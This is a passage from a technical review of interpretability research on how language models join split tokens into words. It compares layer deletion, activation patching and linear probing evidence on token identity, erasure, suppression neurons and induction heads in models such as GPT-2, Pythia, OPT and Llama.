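| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, two OPT models | 2–26% | 5 to 10 | 11 to 17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize the range as 1–5 layers for rotary models and 5–10 for models with learned absolute positions. In their figures for two-token words, every rotary model is at layer 3 or earlier.

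Both groups contain small and large models, so neither size nor depth explains the split. GPT-J-6B reaches 80% at layer 1 and GPT-Neo 1.3B at layer 5. These two models share a tokenizer and training data but differ in position encoding and size, and no one has trained two models that differ only in position encoding to isolate the cause.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a model with learned absolute positions must first identify the previous token, which spreads the transfer over several layers. They call this explanation untested. Kamoda and colleagues' result only partly fits it, since GPT-2 Small already favours nearby tokens in layer 0. But favouring several nearby tokens is less precise than selecting the one just before, so the explanation and the result could both be right. Together, the two studies also show that attention is weak evidence of when the transfer happens. In GPT-2, a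 head in layer 0 already favours the right partner for "iens", but in GPT-2 Large and XL, patching after layer 1 recovers only 2.3% of the gap.

### Words that exist only in pieces

The method's main limit is that it needs a single-token version of every word as a reference, so it excludes the rare words, technical terms and names that tokenizers split in practice. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that they can't tell whether those words go through the same two steps. Canonicity also counts a split as a partial failure if the model represents the word in a different but equally useful way.

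Artificial splits are also unusual input. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) concludes that models can understand such splits but are very unlikely to write them. A model has been trained far more on a name that is always split into the same three pieces than on "_po" and "or", so it might join the name's pieces faster or represent them differently. The Patchscopes results are the best available evidence on real multi-token words, and they also point to early layers, though the method is less exact.

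Split words are also joined in full sentences, not only when the input is a start marker and one word. When Busigin and Pinter placed split words in Wikipedia sentences, a linear probe at layer 2 of Llama-2-7B distinguished successful from failed splits with an AUROC of 0.97. This is weaker evidence than the patching results, because the probe may partly detect last fragments that usually fail, such as a single "n" or "d".

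In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme kind of split on newer models. They gave Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B multiple-choice questions split into single characters, and looked for the normal tokens among the five closest vocabulary entries at each character. On ARC-Easy, they could recover 96.8% of the tokens at the best layer for Gemma, 69.9% for Llama and 53.8% for Qwen.

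To test whether early attention causes this recovery, they blocked attention between characters of the same normal token and left all other attention in place. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered recovery substantially, and blocking it in early layers also reduced accuracy on the questions. This comes much closer to deleting only the joining step, because every layer still runs. But the test blocks attention in several layers at once, so it doesn't show which of them matters most.

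The recovery score is an imperfect guide to how well a model handles character input. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell by 35.8 points, while Qwen's fell by only 2.3. Either Qwen joins characters in a form that the score doesn't measure, or it can answer the questions without recovering every word.

### Comparing the joining layers with the deletion peak

Lad and colleagues ran their deletion sweep on four of the twelve models in the patching study: GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 410M and Pythia 6.9B. Deleting layer 0 was catastrophic in all four. But the last fragment reached the 80% threshold only at layer 3 in the two Pythia models and layer 7 in the two GPT-2 models.

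Both Pythia and GPT-2 collapse when layer 0 is deleted, which suggests that the deletion peak mostly reflects something other than a failure to join words, such as layer 0's role as an extended embedding. If a failure to join words were the main cause, the damage should be concentrated in the first few layers of Pythia and spread over more layers in GPT-2.

A weakness of this comparison is that the 80% threshold marks when the transfer is nearly complete, not when it starts. After a patch at layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, later layers still move information from the unpatched "_err" position to "or", which pulls the result back towards "error". A low score at layer 1 therefore doesn't rule out an earlier start.

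Results from Llama-2-7B, which wasn't in the deletion sweep, show more precisely where joining starts. Patching layer 0 at the last fragment had no effect, and attention in layer 1 was the first component to carry a useful signal about the first fragment. So this model starts joining the fragments one layer later than the layer where the effect of deletion peaks in other models.

When Busigin and Pinter removed the layer 1 MLP's output at the last fragment, average canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any layer. Removing the layer 0 MLP's output did comparable damage. Canonicity stayed above 0.93 when they removed the output of any MLP after layer 3. None of these removals changed the first position of the input, so losing an attention sink can't explain the damage.

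Layer 0 could help in two ways without combining the fragments. Its MLP changes the vector at "or" into a form that layer 1 may need. It also changes the vector at "_po" before the attention heads in layer 1 copy from it. Deleting all of layer 0 would leave those heads with a raw embedding to copy, so the word might not form even if layer 0 moves no useful information between the fragments.

Removing the MLP in layer 0 or layer 1 does similar damage to split words, whereas layer 0 stands out on its own in a deletion sweep. This is another reason to doubt that joining explains the size of the deletion peak. However, the two measures differ, since the MLP test removes one MLP's output at a single position and compares vectors, while the sweep removes a whole layer at every position and compares predictions. Part of the drop to 0.78 may also be unrelated to joining, because removing the layer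 0 MLP could damage the representation of "or" in any context.

Because of this mismatch, the deletion peak can't be used to find the layer where fragments are joined. The patching results still support the claim that early layers join words. The mismatch also fits the view of Lad and colleagues that joining starts just after layer 0, but it weakens their use of catastrophic damage at that layer as a sign of the detokenization stage.

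Deleting a layer after layer 0 does less damage, but this is also poor evidence that joining is over by then. In GPT-2 Large and XL, several layers share the transfer, so when one is deleted, the others may still carry out most of it. Garcia's results for GPT-2 Medium fit this, because removing layers 2 and 3 together did far more damage than removing layer 3 alone.

A sweep could measure joining more directly by running each word twice with the same layer deleted, once whole and once split. Damage that appears in both runs can't be due to joining, since the whole word needs none. The extra damage in the split run would show how much each layer contributes to joining. If the patching results are right, the extra damage should be concentrated in the first few layers of Llama-2-7B and spread over more layers in GPT-2 XL, even if deleting layer 0 ruins the predictions for whole words in both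 models.

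## Checking whether a token's identity is used, overwritten or kept

After a model has joined "_po" and "or" into "poor", its vectors may no longer contain the identities of the two pieces, or later layers may still use those identities. Saying that early layers "consume" a token could mean that they read it, combine it or erase it, and each meaning needs its own test. Researchers have run all three tests on Llama-2-7b.

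| What happened to the token | Test | Result in Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Another position has read it | Patch in a vector from a different word | Attention in layer 1 has the largest effect |
| The model has combined it with its neighbours | Decode the whole word from its last fragment | Works best at layers 5 to 7 for real multi-token words |
| Its identity is no longer recoverable | Train probes to identify the token | Accuracy drops between layers 1 and 9 at the ends of words and names |

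The patching result comes from Busigin and Pinter, the decoding result from Kaplan and colleagues, and the probing result from Feucht and colleagues. The three results are compatible, but only the probes measure what is lost, and their results are easy to misread.

### Why probes can mislead

A linear probe for token identity scores every vocabulary entry with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and picks the entry with the highest score. If the probe succeeds on new text, the vector contains the token's identity, but the model may not use it. For example, after the last layer, the vector at "_po" can no longer affect the prediction at "or", even if a probe can easily identify "_po" from it.

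*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the model's answer, in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count objects in simple images. In the last layers, probes could decode the total count from the vector at a single object's position with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that vector no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from such vectors, but moving an object's vector from the run on a two-object image into the run on a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

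Language models also contain readable information that they fail to use. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the models' accuracy was close to that. But probes read the correct count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model answered wrongly. The probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so the models may fail partly because the information never fully reaches that position.

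A stricter test removes the information and measures whether the model gets worse. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using two-layer models trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions they used hardly affected how well the models closed brackets. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

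The models may still have used nesting depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the attention head's queries and keys instead, they found that the depth and distance directions helped determine where the head attended.

A linear probe can also fail when the token's identity is still encoded. Suppose the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both stand for "or", and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both stand for "er". No linear classifier can get more than three of the four right. But the product of the two entries is always 1 for "or" and −1 for "er", and a later MLP could learn to compute something similar.

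Hiraoka and Inui (2025) encountered this problem in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* when they tried to read a token's letters from its embedding. A linear classifier couldn't do it, so they trained a small neural network, which identified the first letter with over 80% accuracy in three of the four models they tested. If they had used only the linear classifier, they might have concluded that the embeddings contained no information about letters.

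### Erasure at the ends of words and names

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens from the Pile. For each position, separate probes predicted the current token, the next token and each of the three before it. They then tested the probes on names in factual statements and on multi-token words and names in Wikipedia articles.

At the last token of these words and names, the probes' accuracy fell quickly for both the current token and the ones before it. The researchers measured the drop from layer 1 to layer 9, a range they chose based on the shape of the accuracy curves. Starting after the embedding makes sense for the earlier tokens, because the embedding contains no information about them.

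In general text, tested on unseen passages from the Pile, accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell more gradually across the layers, while accuracy for the next token rose. One would expect this if each position gradually changes from representing its input to predicting what follows. At single-token names, the previous token stayed readable with nearly 100% accuracy. This contrast is good evidence that the steep early drop is related to joining tokens.

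When a probe at "or" can no longer identify "_po", only the copy that attention brought to "or" has faded, and the original may still be readable at "_po". Feucht and colleagues are inconsistent about the first and middle tokens of a name. They report no erasure there in the main text, but an appendix shows a weaker drop than at the last token. Either way, these tokens remain more readable than the last one, and later layers can still attend to them.

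The probes' training data may also affect the result. The probes were trained on every kind of token, so they read a token's identity from the directions where most positions store it. If the last tokens of multi-token words store it in different directions, the probes would fail even though the information is still linearly encoded. Feucht and colleagues checked that the names weren't rarer in the training data than other sequences, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. Training separate probes on the last tokens of words would test it.

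They also tried to use erasure to discover which sequences the model treats as units. For a two-token word such as "_po" and "or", their score is

score = (D_or + D_po − D_before) / 5

The probes at "or" assign a probability to each of the word's two tokens, and D_or and D_po are the drops in those probabilities from layer 1 to layer 9. D_before is the sum of three similar drops for tokens that come before the word. The score is high when the model loses information about the word's own tokens but keeps information about the tokens before it.

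In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b, the share was only 5%. The method missed over 98% of the multi-token words in the articles, perhaps partly because it kept only sequences that occurred more than once.

The score also measures more than erasure. Completely erasing both tokens of a two-token word can add at most 2/5, or 0.4, but "storm", which Llama-2-7b received as two tokens, scored 0.716. By the published formula, the rest must come from tokens before the word becoming easier to identify. So erasure is a tendency across many words, and a poor guide to whether the model has combined the tokens of a particular word.

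The vectors may still determine the exact input even where a linear probe fails. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under mild assumptions, different inputs almost surely lead to different vectors. They recover the text one position at a time, trying vocabulary entries until the model reproduces the recorded vector. A linear probe can't run the model or use the preceding text, and it must use the same weights to recognize a token in every context, so its failure is compatible with their result.

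### Neurons that suppress their own token

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) describe a mechanism that could remove a token's identity. They studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of each model, they searched for neurons that detect one to five specific tokens, whatever comes before them. A neuron qualified if it fired at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity.

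The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Voita and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the output matrix, as Lad and colleagues later did, to find which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. The "weather" neuron, in layer 5, raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which are likely to come next, and lowers the score of "weather" itself.

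Over 80% of the token-detecting neurons wrote vectors that pointed away from the tokens they detect. If the directions were random, about half would. OPT uses the same table of vectors for input and output, so these neurons also push the residual stream away from the token's original embedding.

A neuron that subtracts a token's embedding from the stream doesn't necessarily erase the token's identity. If the stream contains the embedding of "weather" at a strength of 1 and a neuron subtracts 0.3, the remaining 0.7 may still identify the token. Voita and colleagues inferred the effect from the weights and didn't switch the neurons off, so it isn't clear how much of the identity the neurons remove. The neurons may serve mainly to stop the model from predicting the same word twice in a row.

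These neurons also don't obviously explain the probe results in Llama. They respond to single tokens in any context, so they should act on single-token words too, but erasure is strongest at the ends of multi-token words. Neurons that detect pairs or triples of tokens would fit better. Voita and colleagues found such neurons, but they give the 80% figure only for single-token detectors.

Suppression is also spread over many layers. In the largest OPT model, each layer has detectors for no more than about 1,500 tokens, mostly different from those detected in the layers below, and the layers together cover over 10,000 tokens. Deleting one layer would therefore stop this kind of suppression for only a small part of the vocabulary, and the effect would be hard to see in a deletion sweep averaged over all tokens.

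### What later layers still need

Models copy exact sequences with induction heads, which depend on token identity well beyond the first few layers. In a text that contains "A B" and later "A" again, a head in an earlier layer marks the position of "B" as coming after "A". The induction head at the second "A" finds that position and copies "B" from it. This works only if the vector there still identifies "B" when the induction head reads it.

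Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, used activation patching to locate these heads in four models. They ranked each head by how much its output raised the probability of the next token in a repeated random sequence. The strongest token-copying heads were spread across layers, but were more likely to be in late ones. In Llama-2-7b, the third strongest was in layer 11, which is after the layers where the probes stopped being able to identify the tokens of words and names.

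To test whether the models need these heads, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with averages. Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still copy and translate English words. When they removed 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, for instance changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning.

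This is causal evidence that later layers use exact token identity, at least when the text has no meaning. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly to Llama-2-7b, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear. The finding is consistent with erasure, because random tokens don't form words and the model may never erase them.

Names are a harder case because the model can write a name's tokens without having kept their identities. Feucht and colleagues found a separate set of heads, mostly in the early to middle layers, that attend to the last token of a word or name and copy the whole unit. Patching one head's output at the position just before a name raised the probability of the name's second token one step later. The vector at the name's last token must therefore contain information that helps produce at least one of the name's tokens.

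To answer a question about one part of a name, such as what Neil Young's first name is, a model could use a representation of the whole name or the original token "Neil". Researchers could test which it uses by replacing the vector at "Neil" after successive layers and finding the depth at which the replacement no longer changes the answer. If this happened after the first few layers, the model would have to get the answer from a later position, such as the end of the name.

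Some information about a word's written form also survives at its last token. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, combined the weights of 80 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b into one linear map and applied it to the vectors of words. Sums such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" led to "dancing" more reliably with the mapped vectors than with the originals. But many of these words may be single tokens, and the researchers chose the best layer for each task, so the result doesn't show how long the pieces of a split word stay readable.

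Spelling also draws on information about the input tokens in later layers. Hiraoka and Inui gave Llama-3-8B single tokens of at least five letters, and it spelled 94% of them correctly. They probed the vector from which the model was about to write each letter, and the probe's accuracy rose sharply at about 45% of the model's depth. This suggests that letters reach the writing position around the middle of the model. But the probe reads what the model is about to write, so it can't show whether the original token is still identifiable at its own position.

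Datta and colleagues provide causal evidence for letter counting. They ran a prompt about one word, such as "ada", and inserted vectors from a run with another, such as "apple". They measured how far this restored the answer for "apple", and found that information about the word moved to later positions from the middle layers onwards. They found no attention head dedicated to this transfer, and patching the attention of any one layer restored less than 5% of the difference.

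Late layers therefore still use information at the word's position that depends on which word it is. That information may be letter counts rather than the raw identity of the word's tokens, since probes could decode letter counts at that position from the early layers onward. The patching results come only from prompts on which the model already favoured the correct answer, and its accuracy over all prompts was close to chance.

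### Three different layers with the same deletion damage

Deleting a layer can't show whether it reads a token's identity, erases it or does neither. For example, a model might have two layers and a residual stream that, at the token "or", is a vector with three entries. The first entry measures how strongly the vector still identifies "or", the second is evidence for the correct next token, and the third is the prediction. The vector starts as (1, 2, 0).

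Layer 1 subtracts the first entry from the second and adds the result to the third, so any remaining token identity weakens the prediction. The model then chooses between two tokens: the correct one, whose score equals the third entry, and another, whose score is 0. The table compares three versions of layer 0.

| What layer 0 does | What it adds | Stream entering layer 1 | Final score | Final score without layer 0 |
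|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads evidence from "_po" | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Erases the identity of "or" | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Doubles the stream | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 4, 0) | 2 | 1 |

In all three models, deleting layer 0 lowers the correct token's probability from 0.88 to 0.73, and the KL divergence is 0.067. Top-1 agreement, entropy and perplexity wouldn't tell the models apart either, because all three models give the same probabilities as each other, both before and after deletion.

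Two other tests distinguish the three models. Replacing the vector at "_po" before layer 0 changes the prediction only in the model that reads from it. After layer 0, the first entry is 1 in the first model, 0 in the second and 2 in the third, so only the second model has lost the identity of "or". In the third, the residual stream vector changes length but not direction.

Swapping the two layers distinguishes only the doubling layer from the others. Layer 1 runs first and adds 1 to the prediction. In the first two models, layer 0 then changes entries that no later layer reads, so the score stays at 1, as it does after deletion. In the third model, layer 0 doubles the whole stream, including the prediction, and the score returns to 2. So a swap that lowers the score doesn't show whether a layer reads the token's identity or erases it.

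The example leaves out normalization. In a real model, the normalization before the output would cancel a doubling of the final stream. Doubling the stream earlier can still affect the result, because later layers then contribute a smaller share of the total.

The size of a contribution also matters in experiments on real split words. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP in Llama-2-7b by factors from 0 to 4. The split word matched the whole word best at the normal strength, and the match got worse as the output grew further, even though the output's direction was unchanged.
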